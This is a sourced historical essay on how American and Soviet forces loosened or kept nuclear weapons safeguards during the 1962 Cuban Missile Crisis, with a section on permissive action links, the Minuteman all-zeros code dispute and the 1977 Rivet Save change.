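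Guards were scarce at dispersal airfields in both the West and the East. At the interceptors' home bases, a tall chain-link fence, alarms and a guarded entrance protected the Genie stores, but three of the western dispersal sites, Siskiyou County Airport, Williams Air Force Base and Fresno, lacked proper security fencing and lighting. The 28th Air Division used mechanics and other staff as guards, supervised by the few trained air police available, and reported no serious incident. In the East, the 26th Air Division sent 77 air police to its dispersal airfields during the first three hours of the alert. The last of them arrived shortly before midnight, and many of the extra guards had little security experience.

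Siskiyou, in northern California, was the worst equipped. McMullen and colleagues write that it had almost nothing for the Air Force except a runway and a converted dental van. Seven F-102As with GAR-11s landed there on the first evening, before any fuel had arrived. They were meant to be ready at 15 minutes' notice, but because the airport had no navigational aids, they could operate only in good visibility. CONAD agreed on 24 October to bring them home, but bad weather kept them there until the 26th.

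At Williams, in Arizona, a civilian contractor draining fuel from an armed interceptor overfilled his truck and spilled at least 15 gallons under it. He was about to start the engine when several men grabbed him by the collar and pulled him out. Fire crews already standing by dealt with the spill.

A more serious accident happened at Hulman Field, near Terre Haute, Indiana. According to the historian Michael Dobbs, an F-106 arriving with a nuclear weapon aboard ran off the end of the runway. There was no explosion. The peacetime ban was meant to prevent this kind of accident, and the risk of an overrun was higher at an unfamiliar airfield than at home.

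### The sabotage alarm of 26 October

On 26 October a guard at Duluth, Minnesota, fired at an intruder, probably a bear, and raised the sabotage alarm. Someone mistook the klaxon that followed for an order to take off. Interceptors began to move before they were called back.

It is unclear where the aircraft were. The 30th Air Division's chapter in McMullen and colleagues places the misread klaxon at Duluth itself. The more common account, which follows Sagan's *The Limits of Safety*, places it at Volk Field in Wisconsin, about 200 miles to the south. In that version, the guard's alarm also set off alarms at other bases, and a wiring fault at Volk sounded the klaxon that ordered interceptors into the air. The pilots knew there would be no drills during the alert, so they thought war had begun. An officer stopped them by driving towards the runway and flashing his lights.

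The two places would have been easy to confuse, because by January 1963 Volk Field was the dispersal base for Duluth's own F-106 squadron, according to a list in Ray's history of the dispersal. The divisional history was written soon after the event, within the command responsible, whereas Sagan published three decades later. But Sagan's version depends on a wiring fault at a second base, so a mistaken name alone would not explain it. The divisional history is the better evidence for the location, but it is not enough to rule out Volk Field.

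How much the dispersal was to blame depends on where the mistake happened. If it happened at Volk Field, moving armed aircraft to a poorly prepared base helped cause it, and those aircraft would have been carrying nuclear weapons. If it happened at Duluth, it could have occurred without any dispersal. The first aircraft to respond there might have been the pair that each squadron kept at five minutes' notice to identify unknown aircraft, which carried only conventional weapons. In either case, aircraft started to move because of a false signal, and people stopped them.

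Two weeks later, on 9 November, ADC issued a new procedure for reporting suspected sabotage. A guard would notify a central security post, which would pass a first report up the chain of command. A second, more urgent report would follow only if a preliminary investigation could not rule out sabotage. An airman soon triggered the system by taking a short cut through a restricted area, and it worked well. It is not clear whether ADC introduced the procedure because of the Duluth alarm, but it gave people time to find a harmless cause, such as the bear at Duluth, before others reacted.

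### The safety programme and the totals

ADC began bringing its dispersed interceptors home on 17 November. By Ray's count, crews had loaded and unloaded about 2,200 nuclear weapons during the crisis, and interceptors had carried 707 weapons on 517 flights totalling 350 hours. The first wave made up only about a third of those flights. The rest came later, when there had been time to add precautions, so the suspension of the ban extended beyond the initial emergency move.

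Ray reports "not a single serious accident" involving either weapon and credits ADC's nuclear safety programme. He presumably did not count the Hulman Field accident as serious because the weapon did not detonate. ADC also lost an F-102 and its pilot on a flight from Paine Field on 10 November, but the divisional account does not mention a nuclear weapon aboard. The safety programme gives some reason to think that the record was not all luck, though how much an accident-free record can prove is a separate question.

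ADC had created a directorate for missile and nuclear safety in 1958. Each unit with nuclear weapons faced a thorough inspection at least every 18 months, and from about 1960 ADC authorised a full-time safety officer for each. In 1960 inspectors found that instructions were not reaching everyone and that units handled weapons differently. ADC then set up a priority message system for nuclear instructions and sent a team of specialists round the bases to make sure that crews followed the same procedures. ADC units reported about 90,000 movements of Genies and 3,000 of GAR-11s in 1962, so the crews who did the extra loading in October were well practised, although the airfields were not well prepared.

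### Requests for looser rules

After the crisis, ADC again sought several changes that Ray describes as loosening the safety rules "a notch or two". It wanted to let interceptors on 15-minute alert taxi under their own power with Genies loaded, to test how quickly they would respond to a dispersal order. It wanted to ferry Genies to dispersal airfields even at DEFCON 5, with the rocket igniter disconnected. It also wanted to let armed interceptors take off at DEFCON 3 instead of DEFCON 1, to disperse and to identify unknown aircraft.

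By mid-1963 ADC had obtained only the first of its three requests. Permission to taxi came in April, on condition that obstacles prevented an unauthorised take-off. Some bases could not meet this condition, and ADC was ready to give up taxiing if it could still start the engines. It was still waiting for an answer on the other two requests, both of which the rules for the GAR-11 already allowed.

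The crisis had shown that ADC could fly Genies without a disaster, but the peacetime rule was still hard to change. By late 1963 the Atomic Energy Commission, the Air Force and the Department of Defense had all agreed to the remaining requests, but the President still had to sign. Final approval came in 1964, according to Ray. It had taken more than a year to turn an exception made in one afternoon in October 1962 into a rule. After that, ADC could have repeated the dispersal at DEFCON 3 without setting aside any rules.

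## Strategic bombers and test missiles at DEFCON 2

During its October 1962 alert, SAC more than doubled the number of nuclear weapons it had ready to use, mostly by following existing plans. It loaded more bombers on the ground, flew more with bombs aboard and sent its B-47s to other airfields, many of them civilian or reserve. Some of these measures weakened safeguards, but many left the safeguards unchanged and only created more opportunities for them to fail.

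### More armed bombers

The table gives the figures that Norris reports for SAC's forces shortly before the alert and at its peak.

| Ready for use | 19 October | 4 November |
|---|---|---|
| Bombers | 653 | 1,479 |
| Long-range missiles | 112 | 182 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1,422 | 2,952 |
| Tanker aircraft | 358 | 1,003 |

A bomber on ground alert stood with its weapons loaded and its crew nearby, ready to take off within 15 minutes. According to Strategic Air Command's own history of alert operations (1991), the command set out at the start of Kennedy's presidency to keep half of its bombers and tankers in this state, and reached that level in July 1961. In October 1962 it armed the remaining bombers as its emergency war plan prescribed. This loosened a safeguard by ending the peacetime separation of bomb and bomber for those aircraft.

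The airborne alert was different, because its bombers flew with nuclear weapons in peacetime too. B-52 take-offs jumped to 66 a day on 22 October and reached 75 a day by 5 November. Two of the bombers each day watched the early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland, so that SAC would know if an attack destroyed it. Each bomber typically carried either four bombs or two larger ones, with a combined yield of 4.4 to 7.6 megatons. Flights averaged more than 22 hours, and about 65 armed bombers were in the air at any moment, according to Burr.

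SAC needed high-level permission for flights like these. *Briefing for the President on SAC Operations with Sealed-Pit Weapons* (July 1958) requested authority to fly such weapons on alert, at stated frequencies and with stated safety controls. By 1961 SAC had flown more than 6,000 airborne alert sorties, which it had to describe in public as "indoctrination training". SAC was therefore used to such flights by October 1962, but the larger number needed new approval, which General Taylor gave. The Joint Chiefs ordered the flights back to their normal level on 21 November.

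A simple formula separates greater exposure from weaker safeguards:

expected nuclear accidents = N × p × q

The expected number of accidental nuclear explosions is the number of flights multiplied by the chance that a flight ends in a crash and the chance that a crash causes a nuclear explosion. Relaxing a safety rule raises one or both of those chances. In the month of the alert, B-52s made 2,088 airborne alert flights, nearly six times the roughly 350 they would have made at the peacetime rate of 12 a day. If, for illustration, one flight in 5,000 ended in a crash, the chance of at least one crash during the month would have risen from about 7% to about 34%, even if every crew followed the peacetime rules. If a relaxed rule had also doubled the chance that a crash caused a nuclear explosion, the expected number of such explosions would have risen nearly twelvefold.

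Greater exposure can also raise p, because a large alert tires crews and wears out aircraft. SAC postponed non-essential maintenance at its British bases to keep as many bombers ready as it could, according to the National Security Archive's *Secrets of the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2016). That might have made a failure slightly more likely without anyone waiving a safety rule. Norris reports no accidents in the 2,511 flights that SAC's bombers made between 23 October and 26 November, with 8,101 weapons aboard.

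The most alarming incident that occurred without any loosening of the rules involved fighters. On 27 October an American U-2 lost its way on a flight to the North Pole and strayed into Soviet airspace. At least six Soviet interceptors took off to shoot it down. SAC asked for fighters to protect it, and two F-102s took off from Galena in Alaska with nuclear air-to-air missiles, which Air Force rules allowed them to carry at DEFCON 3. The two sides' fighters never met, but if they had, the American pilots would have had nuclear weapons in a dogfight near the Soviet border.

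### B-47s at airfields that did not expect them

On 22 October the Joint Chiefs told SAC to carry out its existing plans for dispersing its B-47 medium-range bombers from 15 bases, and the first bombers left within two hours. Norris counts 32 destinations. Russell, in *Cuban Missile Crisis*, an official Air Force account, says there were about forty and describes them as "predetermined" military bases and civil airports.

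SAC had chosen the airfields in advance, but it had not always told the people who worked there. McMullen and colleagues write that B-47s arrived with little or no warning at four airfields in the Midwest. Eight landed at Duluth, Minnesota, in the early hours of 23 October, and groups of four went to Milwaukee, Hulman Field in Indiana and Clinton County in Ohio. Air defence information officers knew too little to explain the bombers to the press. One newspaper reported "Mystery Bombers at Milwaukee", and another wrote that the jets were reportedly armed.

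The B-47 bombers at Duluth came from Lincoln, Nebraska, with 45 support staff, who did not know which runways and taxiways were hazardous or how much weight the pavement could bear. The Air National Guard, a part-time force, had to move its own fighters to a closed runway so that the bombers could use its parking area. The base also had to find guards, fuel and transport for the bombers, whose crews slept in the gymnasium until they could move to a hotel. Neither the local fighter group nor the Guard had agreed to support the bombers, although SAC teams had visited Duluth in 1960 and 1961 and the fighter group had once held a copy of SAC's dispersal order, code-named Clutch Pedal.

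Hulman and Clinton County were already struggling to support ADC's interceptors. At Hulman the runway was in poor condition and the barrier meant to stop aircraft was badly placed, which may have contributed to the F-106 accident there on 22 October. The four B-47s arrived the next day. Clinton County normally operated fully only during summer training, and in mid-November its control tower was still open for just 13 hours a day. Air Force inspectors who visited the region's dispersal airfields that month recommended round-the-clock staffing and cleaner parking areas at Clinton County. They found no faults in weapons handling at any of the airfields.

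It is unclear how many written rules the B-47 dispersal relaxed. For the four Midwestern airfields, McMullen and colleagues mention no spacing waiver like Oxnard's. The airfields may have had enough room, or nobody may have taken the time to request a waiver. Either way, SAC had moved nuclear bombers from bases built for them to places where the local staff were learning the job as they did it.

### Letting the bombers through

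If war came, SAC's bombers would have to fly out through the air defences of North America, where interceptors and ground-based missiles carried nuclear warheads. Each air defence region kept books of SAC's strike routes so that it could recognise the bombers and let them pass. When the alert began, these books were incomplete throughout CONAD because the procedure for supplying the information was changing. The region that covered Duluth and Hulman made what its historian called "frantic efforts" to get the missing sheets from SAC, but did not have them all until early November, after the most dangerous part of the crisis was over.

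The gaps in this safeguard existed before the alert, but the alert made them more dangerous by putting far more bombers on alert, some at airfields where the air defence staff had not expected any. If SAC had launched its force, radar operators might have had to distinguish hundreds of American bombers from Soviet ones within a few hours. A bomber flying north from Minnesota would not have looked much like an attacker, but one that turned back or flew an unexpected route could have been harder to identify.

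The same region cancelled or postponed its training exercises after going to DEFCON 3, because someone might have mistaken a simulated attack for a real one. It did not resume training with simulated radar tracks until 14 November, after staff had worked out how to keep them separate from real ones.

### Warheads and a test launch at Vandenberg

Nobody took similar care at Vandenberg Air Force Base on the Californian coast, where Air Force Systems Command tested long-range missiles. On 24 October SAC took over some of these missiles under the same emergency arrangement as at Malmstrom. According to Norris, SAC crews had already replaced the test staff and contractors at the Minuteman silos on 23 October. The crews programmed in targets and swapped the test nose cones for nuclear warheads. By 30 October nine of Vandenberg's missiles had warheads: one Atlas, three Titans and five Minutemen.

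This was another planned loosening, since test launchers would not normally have held nuclear weapons. Norris describes no extra precautions comparable to the locked lids at Malmstrom. On 4 November, more than two weeks before SAC left DEFCON 2, the two organisations agreed to return the missiles to testing.

At 4 a.m. on 26 October, Systems Command launched an Atlas without a warhead from the same base, in a test scheduled before the crisis. The arms control specialist Michael Krepon quotes Sagan's account of the launch in *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (Arms Control Wonk, 2010). Sagan writes that the launch went ahead without further orders from political leaders in Washington, who were watching the readiness of Soviet missiles in Cuba and did not know about the test.

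Krepon wonders whether the base commander failed to see the connection or wanted to send Moscow a message. The first seems more likely, because the launch was already approved and could go ahead unless someone decided to stop it. Responsibility was also split between Systems Command, which was at DEFCON 3 and running a test programme, and SAC, which was at DEFCON 2 and preparing other missiles at the same base for war.

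The sequence could have looked ominous to the Soviets. General Power had just announced SAC's readiness over an open channel. An agent near the base might then have reported that crews were fitting warheads, and later that a missile had taken off before dawn. A ship offshore could have picked up signals from the launch. Norris notes that the Soviet Navy kept a trawler equipped for this outside the American submarine base at Holy Loch in Scotland. Observers on land or at sea could not have been sure that the missile carried only a test nose cone.

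There are also reasons to think the danger was small. Krepon considers it fortunate that Moscow had no early-warning satellite to detect the launch. The missile flew out over the Pacific, and a nuclear war was unlikely to begin with a single missile. Soviet observers were also used to American tests. On the same day, the United States used a Thor rocket to explode a nuclear warhead 30 miles above the Pacific near Johnston Island. The Soviet Union carried out seven nuclear tests of its own between 20 and 28 October. Neither Krepon nor Norris reports any Soviet reaction to the Atlas. However, the lack of a satellite also left Moscow less able to check a frightening report.

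Keeping armed and unarmed missiles on one base also created a risk of launching the wrong one. The Atlas that had been ready for war since 24 October returned to test status on 1 November and flew as a test on 14 November. The test was safe only if a crew had removed the warhead and nobody had confused the missile with another. There is no sign that anyone came close to such a mistake.

### Nuclear-armed aircraft in Europe

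General Lauris Norstad, who commanded NATO and American forces in Europe, did not want a visible alert there. Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, warned him on 22 October that mobilisation had sometimes caused wars, and Norstad shared this concern. That day he told his commanders to improve security and check their supplies, but to avoid measures that the other side might consider provocative. The U.S. Air Forces in Europe's declassified *Chronology of USAFE Response to the Cuban Crisis* (1962) records the instruction.

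On 23 October, with Norstad's agreement, the air force commander in Europe ordered a gradual, "discreet" increase in readiness. It included a plan to reassign the nuclear targets of three squadrons in Germany to units in Britain, freeing the squadrons for conventional fighting over Berlin. On 27 October, often described as the most dangerous day of the crisis, strike units that had more than 70% of their aircraft ready could return the rest to normal training. On 1 November, Norstad blocked a plan to move a fighter-bomber squadron from France to a forward base.

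SAC's own bombers in Britain, however, were under a separate chain of command. They went to DEFCON 2 and stayed there until mid-November. The National Security Archive, drawing on a book by the historian Ken Young, writes that SAC kept its preparations in Britain unobtrusive to avoid alarming the public. Because the agreement over the bases was informal, British prime ministers had no say over whether or how SAC would use its nuclear forces in their country.

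Despite Norstad's caution, fighter-bombers also carried nuclear weapons. Norris writes that on 25 October, 37 American aircraft on quick-reaction alert in Europe and Turkey were loaded with them. Their pilots waited nearby, ready to take off within 15 minutes. Many of the targets were airfields in East Germany.

American policy was to keep custody of nuclear warheads in Europe until their release was authorised. Even during the crisis, SAC kept custody of the warheads when it handed the Jupiter missiles in Turkey over to Turkish crews on 22 October. Custody gave less protection when the bomb was already loaded on an alert aircraft. In December 1960 members of Congress and Harold Agnew of the Los Alamos laboratory had visited NATO air bases. At one in Germany they found a loaded aircraft so lightly guarded that little could have stopped its pilot from starting an unauthorised bombing mission.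 The visit led to recommendations for coded locks inside the weapons.

In April 1962 Kennedy prohibited the loading of bombs onto F-100 fighter-bombers because the weapons did not yet have such locks. On 27 October, according to Norris, the generals persuaded him to reverse the order. The chronology of the U.S. Air Forces in Europe records that the Joint Chiefs authorised something that day. Censors have withheld the details as nuclear weapons information, so the passage may well concern the F-100s.

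Norris thinks that the 37 aircraft loaded on the 25th probably included F-100s, but Kennedy did not lift the ban until two days later. Norris may be wrong about the type of aircraft, or the ban may have covered only some of the bombs that an F-100 could carry. Otherwise, units in Europe loaded the bombs while the President's order still forbade it.

If Norris is right about the reversal, it was the best authorised loosening of the crisis, because Kennedy lifted a specific safety rule that he had imposed himself six months earlier. He had imposed it because of missing locks, and they were still missing when he lifted it.

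## Locks on nuclear weapons and the disputed all-zeros code

The bombs that Kennedy kept off the F-100s in April 1962 lacked the coded locks called permissive action links (PALs). The United States developed PALs mainly to keep control of weapons stationed with its allies, and its own officers resisted them. In a long dispute over a similar lock on the Minuteman missile, a former launch officer says that SAC set the code to 00000000 and let every crew know, which the Air Force denies. The missile's manuals resolve much of the dispute, but neither side is entirely right.

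### How the locks work

The inner workings of PALs are secret. In *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, the computer security researcher Bellovin (2004) infers from public documents that PALs control switches on the high-voltage path to the detonators, so that no current could get through without the right code.

Stronglinks also respond to only one signal, but they protect against accidents. Their signal need not be secret, as long as a fire or crash would almost never produce it. A PAL has to stop a person trying to arm the weapon, so it fails if that person knows the code.

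Some of the earliest locks were mechanical combination locks, which allowed unlimited guesses (Elliott 2005, *US Nuclear Weapon Safety and Control*). Electromechanical locks with four-digit codes came next. Later versions had longer codes and stopped accepting guesses after a few wrong ones, and according to Bellovin, a weapon with a modern PAL permanently disables itself after too many. The table shows how much difference these changes make, assuming for illustration that a thief can try one code every ten seconds and that a lock with a limit allows ten tries.

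| Digits in the code | Possible codes | Time to try them all without a limit | Chance of success in ten tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10,000 | 28 hours | 1 in 1,000 |
| 6 | 1 million | 116 days | 1 in 100,000 |
| 12 | 1 trillion | About 317,000 years | 1 in 100 billion |

A four-digit lock with no limit on guesses would therefore have delayed a thief by about a day at most. That might still have been long enough for troops to recover the weapon. A skilled thief might not have needed to guess the code. Bellovin writes that bypassing an early PAL was difficult but possible. Some PALs carried false markings to mislead anyone without the manual.

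### Weapons with allies and Memorandum 160

By 1960 American warheads were on allied aircraft and missiles in several European countries. Elliott writes that the first reason for PALs was to stop an ally, not an enemy, from using a weapon. Bellovin lists some worries of the time: the Soviet Union greatly feared the Germans, Washington did not fully trust the French, and Greece and Turkey were hostile to each other. Congress pressed for tighter control, especially after members saw lightly guarded aircraft in Germany.

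On 6 June 1962 Kennedy signed *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160*. It committed the government to buying locks for "all nuclear weapons now dispersed and to be dispersed to NATO commands", whether American or allied forces would use them. Kennedy chose the widest of five options that his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had sent him on 29 May.

| Option | Weapons that would get locks | Expected completion | Expected cost |
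|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy, and bombs for allied aircraft on quick-reaction alert | June 1963 | $2.9 million |
| 2 | All weapons for allied NATO forces, except British systems based in Britain | October 1963 | $8.1 million |
| 3 | All weapons for allied NATO forces | December 1963 | $10.2 million |
| 4 | Option 3, plus weapons for American forces in NATO, except American systems based in Britain | March 1964 | $15.2 million |
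| 5 | Option 4, plus American systems based in Britain and carrier aircraft in European waters | August 1964 | $23.4 million |

None of the options included missiles based in the United States. Many popular accounts get this wrong, including Today I Found Out's *For Nearly Two Decades the Nuclear Launch Code at all Minuteman Silos*, which says Kennedy ordered PALs for every nuclear device. On 10 August 1963, fourteen months after Kennedy signed the memorandum, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) postponed the decision on whether to put PALs on Minuteman until officials had considered a feasibility report. If SAC later defeated a lock on Minuteman, it was not disobeying Memorandum 160.

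Commonplace Facts' *The Nuclear Launch Code* (2020) describes the memorandum's scope correctly but says that the work was finished by September 1962, for $23 million. The cost matches Wiesner's estimate, but the date is far too early. Wiesner expected the work to last until August 1964, and the National Security Council was still trying to speed it up in March 1963 (*Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL*, 1963). Even the smallest option would have been eight months from completion when the missile crisis began, so most of these locks could not have been in place when the alert in Europe started. According to Bellovin, some weapons in Greece or Turkey still had no locks in 1974.

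Wiesner's memo lists four things a lock might do: stop a single deranged person, satisfy the legal and political requirements for American control, prevent American or allied forces from firing without orders in a crisis or in combat, or make a weapon useless to anyone who seized it. He thought existing safeguards already dealt with part of the danger from a deranged individual. Making a seized weapon useless would need further development, so that the weapon destroyed itself if someone tried to bypass the lock. But he expected the available locks to "certainly deter" unauthorised use by troops "during periods of high tension or military combat".

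### Why officers objected

The most serious objection was that a lost code or a broken radio link could stop a launch the President had ordered. Copying the codes to lower levels of command reduces this danger, but, as Elliott points out, more people can then misuse or leak them.

Wiesner replied that headquarters could send the code wherever it could send an order to fire. A unit that could not receive the code could not receive the order either, so it would have had no authority to fire even without a lock. This is a good answer unless the local commander has been authorized in advance to fire, which is called pre-delegation. That commander may be allowed to fire after losing contact with headquarters, but the lock prevents it. Giving such commanders the codes solves this problem but also makes them physically able to fire when they should not.

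Wiesner also told Kennedy that, if circumstances demanded it, headquarters could release the combination to the American custodian in the field and "revert to the state of readiness and control that exists today". This must have made the locks easier for the armed forces to accept, but it also undermined one of the locks' main purposes, which was to prevent unauthorised use in periods of high tension, when a commander would be most likely to want the codes released. Wiesner did not say which circumstances would justify releasing a code, or whether anyone would change it afterwards.

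Some people also worried that hastily built locks might jam and leave a weapon unusable. Wiesner conceded that the equipment "leaves something to be desired", but believed there was general agreement that it was simple enough that it would not make the weapons less reliable.

Officers also took the locks as a sign of distrust, and Bellovin writes that they resented the idea that anyone would doubt the American military. The original name, "Prohibited Action Link", probably added to the resentment, and "permissive" was more tactful. But there was distrust within the military too. Bellovin quotes a general who "used to worry that General Power was not stable" and that Power could, under certain conditions, launch SAC's force. Bellovin attributes the remark to Lauris Norstad, but other accounts attribute it to Horace Wade, who served under Power.

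SAC also worried that locks would slow down a launch when minutes mattered. This was a fairly weak objection, since entering a code takes seconds, but waiting for a code that never arrived would have been much worse. In a letter that Arms Control Wonk published as *Blair on The Ever-Ready Nuclear Misileer* (2008), the former launch officer Bruce Blair wrote that SAC feared "decapitation", an attack that would kill or cut off the people who sent the orders. The arms control specialist Jeffrey Lewis, quoted by Commonplace Facts, agrees that SAC generally resisted technical safeguards for fear that they would make its weapons harder to use in a war. He calls its emphasis on readiness over safety "unwise in the extreme", though he admits that this is hindsight.

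According to Bellovin, the generals came to accept PALs in Europe because the locks let the Army place weapons closer to the front with less risk that Soviet troops would capture and use them. The more exposed positions offset part of the safety the locks had added.

### The all-zeros claim and the denial

Blair (2004) made the claim that later became famous in *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark*. In January 2004 he asked Robert McNamara, Secretary of Defense for most of the 1960s, about the locks on Minuteman. McNamara said he had personally seen to their installation and thought them essential to central control. When Blair told him that everyone had known the combination, McNamara said he was "absolutely shocked and outraged" and wanted to know who had authorised it.

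According to Blair, SAC had "quietly decided" to set the locks to all zeros so that they could not interfere with a wartime launch. He recalled that his launch checklist told the crew to make sure nobody had accidentally dialled any digit other than zero. Blair was in the Air Force from 1972 to 1974, and his crew was responsible for ten Minuteman missiles, with backup responsibility for 40 more, according to the National Park Service. He therefore saw first-hand what crews did in those years, but he did not witness SAC's original decision, for which his column gives no source.

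The claim spread widely in 2013, and the House Armed Services Committee asked the military whether it was true. Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014) reports the military's answer that a code of eight zeros "has never been used to enable" a Minuteman missile. Enabling a missile makes it ready to accept a launch command. According to Commonplace Facts, the Air Force also said in its reply that a crew must first enable the missile and that two centres must then command the launch, using codes that the centres do not store. Blair called the reply misleading at best.

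Nextgov dates the alleged all-zeros setting from 1962 to 1977. The starting date looks too early, because the Defense Department had not decided about PALs for Minuteman by August 1963. The setting is therefore poor evidence about the safeguards at Malmstrom during the missile crisis.

In March 2015 Blair published a longer reply based on the missile's technical manuals. The edition in force from June 1973 describes a launch enable panel with eight thumbwheels, small numbered dials turned with a finger. According to the manual, the crew left these at 00000000 under normal conditions. To enable the missiles, a crew member turned a switch 45 degrees to the right. The launch checklist includes a step for turning this switch but none for entering a code, and it doesn't mention an unlock code.

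In the manual dated 1 March 1978, the normal setting is instead a row of six P7s, and a new step requires the crew to insert an unlock code before turning the switch. The Air Force's document for Congress showed this newer panel. Blair complained that Congress would think the same procedure had been in place throughout the 1970s.

### What the manuals settle

The panel read all zeros under normal conditions, as the 1973 manual shows. The checklist had no step for changing the dials, so they presumably stayed at zero during a launch. Blair writes that he and thousands of other former crew members can attest to this. Some former launch officers dispute his account, but the manual is better evidence than anyone's memory of a control panel decades later. The manual does not show when or why the practice began.

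It is much less clear that 00000000 unlocked the missiles. According to the 1973 manual, when the crew turned the switch, a "secure code" became available to the panel that sent the enable command. SAC's official history for 1977, which Blair also quotes, says that SAC had to remove the enable code from the launch control centre. Both passages suggest that the real code was stored in the equipment, and that eight zeros on the dials meant only that the crew had nothing to add. If so, the Air Force's denial was literally true, and Blair was wrong to call the zeros the unlock code.

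The Air Force's argument would still fail, because Blair's main point was that the crew needed no secret from outside. It makes little difference to a disloyal crew whether the code is eight zeros or a random number already loaded in the machine, since the crew turns a switch in both cases. The same is true for terrorists who seize a centre, the danger Blair raised with the Air Force after leaving it in 1974.

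Before 1977, the separate enabling step still gave some of the protection against stray launch signals that the Fletcher Committee had wanted in 1961. If the stored code was random, it would also have stopped an outsider from sending a false command through a tapped underground cable. The arrangement offered almost no protection against the crew itself.

Whether the panel was a PAL depends on the definition. The Defense Department's definition, which Commonplace Facts quotes, includes equipment outside the weapon that prevents launching until someone inserts a prescribed code. The 1978 panel fits this definition, but the 1973 panel does not, since nobody had to insert anything. War on the Rocks uses the term more narrowly, for locks on warheads, and uses "enabling codes" for missiles. Elliott accepts the all-zeros story but notes that an eight-digit code matches none of the usual PAL categories.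 He also notes that the locks on silo-based missiles are sometimes called permissive enable links. Blair called the Minuteman locks PALs in 2004, but in 2015 he referred only to the enable panel.

Under either definition, this safeguard had not been fully effective before 1977, and McNamara's reaction suggests that he had been counting on it.

### Rivet Save

In 1977 SAC took the enable code out of the launch control centres. Blair wrote in a 2004 column that he had pressed the Air Force to activate the locks as protection against terrorists, and had published an article on the subject in 1977. But according to the SAC history he quoted in 2015, SAC made the change so that one member of each crew could sleep on duty.

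The programme, called Rivet Save, was meant to save money. The National Park Service's *Missileers* describes the old system, in which crews spent up to 40 hours at a site, alternating between shifts underground and rest upstairs. Craig Manson, a former launch officer, remembered three eight-hour shifts below, "during which you were not supposed to sleep", with two eight-hour breaks between them. In July 1977 a single 24-hour shift underground replaced this system.

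Nuclear Companion's *Rapid Execution and Combat Targeting* says that the change cut the number of Minuteman crew members by a third. It gives the old tour as 36 hours, which would explain the saving. If a crew worked twelve hours below, rested for twelve and worked another twelve, it needed 36 hours on site to provide 24 hours of watch. A crew whose members could sleep in turn at the console needed only 24.

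The difficulty was the two-person rule. An officer who is asleep cannot notice a colleague tampering with the launch equipment. SAC's answer, according to the passage that Blair quotes, had two parts:

1. It removed the enable code from the centre, so that the crew could no longer enable its missiles independently.
2. It installed a new panel that could enable them only after the crew entered an unlock code. That code would arrive in the emergency action message, the coded order that authorised a launch.

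After this, an officer who was awake while the other slept could not launch without a code that was not available in the room. Two disloyal officers would have lacked the code too, so the new lock gave more protection than the rule it was meant to replace. SAC had strengthened one safeguard so that it could relax another. The objection about lost codes still applied, since a crew that never received the code could not launch. SAC now accepted that risk, at least partly because the change would save it a lot of money.

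According to Blair, crews had been sleeping on duty for years and the Air Force had ignored it. If so, Rivet Save reduced watchfulness less than the change in rules suggests. It mostly allowed what crews were already doing, and it added a real lock.

Blair still considered the nap a mistake. In his 2008 letter he wrote that the officer on watch sometimes fell asleep too, and that crews pulled the circuit breakers on alarms to rest better. An unlock code cannot fully make up for this, because crews also have to notice and block a suspicious command from another centre. But the lock made such a command less likely, since a rogue crew would have needed the code before its launch command could work. The timers also gave some protection. In 1996 a single centre's launch command could take effect only after at least 30 minutes on one version of Minuteman and at least six hours on another.

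The unlock code also did not give the President physical control of the missiles. Blair writes that the military held the codes and spread them among several commanders so that one attack could not destroy them all. The President's own codes were neither necessary nor sufficient to unlock a missile. The 1977 change took the power to launch away from the crews, but commanders above them still had it.

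### When both officers had to stay awake

The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Weapon Systems* (1996) shows how this trade-off worked two decades later. One officer could sleep, but both had to be awake if the codes might have been compromised, the blast door was open, a tamper seal was broken or in doubt, or only one centre was controlling the missiles. Both also had to be awake for most visitors. The two-person rule therefore applied again whenever something weakened the protection that had replaced it.

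The rules applied "even during war". A commander could depart from a particular rule in an emergency, but nobody could fire a weapon without an authenticated order. Some rules changed with the alert level. If a squadron had only one working centre, its crew normally had to erase the launch codes there and leave only the code for blocking a launch. At certain levels of advanced readiness, the crew could keep the launch codes, but a second crew had to join it as soon as the situation allowed, and both crews then had to authenticate an order before anyone acted on it.

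This is close to what Colonel Andrus's men did at Malmstrom in 1962, but by 1996 it was a written plan with stated conditions. The two crews again shared one room, but at least two of the four officers had to be awake at all times, and they would still have needed an unlock code from outside to enable the missiles.

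## Soviet forces in 1962 and the alerts of 1969, 1973 and 1983

Soviet forces also loosened nuclear safeguards, and American forces did so again after 1962. During the missile crisis, however, Soviet leaders mostly tightened control. While American commanders were setting safety rules aside, they told their general in Cuba, in increasingly firm terms, not to use the nuclear weapons he had there.

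### Warheads in Cuba and General Pliyev's orders

Two Soviet ships carried 158 nuclear warheads to Cuba in October 1962. The table combines a count by weapon from the National Security Archive (2013) with Norris's total for each ship. The *Indigirka* arrived on 4 October and the *Aleksandrovsk* on 23 or 25 October, depending on the source.

| Weapon | Warheads | Ship | Did crews need codes from Moscow? |
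|---|---|---|---|
| R-12 medium-range missile | 36 | *Indigirka* | Yes |
| R-14 intermediate-range missile | 24 | *Aleksandrovsk* (never unloaded) | Yes |
| FKR cruise missile | 80 | 36 on *Indigirka*, 44 on *Aleksandrovsk* | No |
| Luna short-range rocket | 12 | *Indigirka* | No |
| Bomb for the Il-28 aircraft | 6 | *Indigirka* | No |

Nikolai Beloborodov was in charge of all the warheads, while Igor Statsenko commanded the long-range missiles. According to Norris, the R-12 warheads were kept apart from the missiles, in vans parked near the missile sites. Statsenko reported in December that his division could have fired from all 24 launchers on 27 October, but Norris, also citing Statsenko, counts only six to eight working missiles on 28 October.

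General Issa Pliyev commanded the Soviet forces in Cuba. He probably could not have fired the long-range missiles without Moscow, but only his orders stopped him from using the 98 short-range weapons. On 8 September the Defence Ministry drafted an order that would have let commanders in Cuba decide to use these weapons if the United States attacked and they could not reach Moscow. The defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, never signed it. General Anatoly Gribkov, one of the planners of the deployment, said in 1992 that commanders had received the same authority orally before they left for Cuba.

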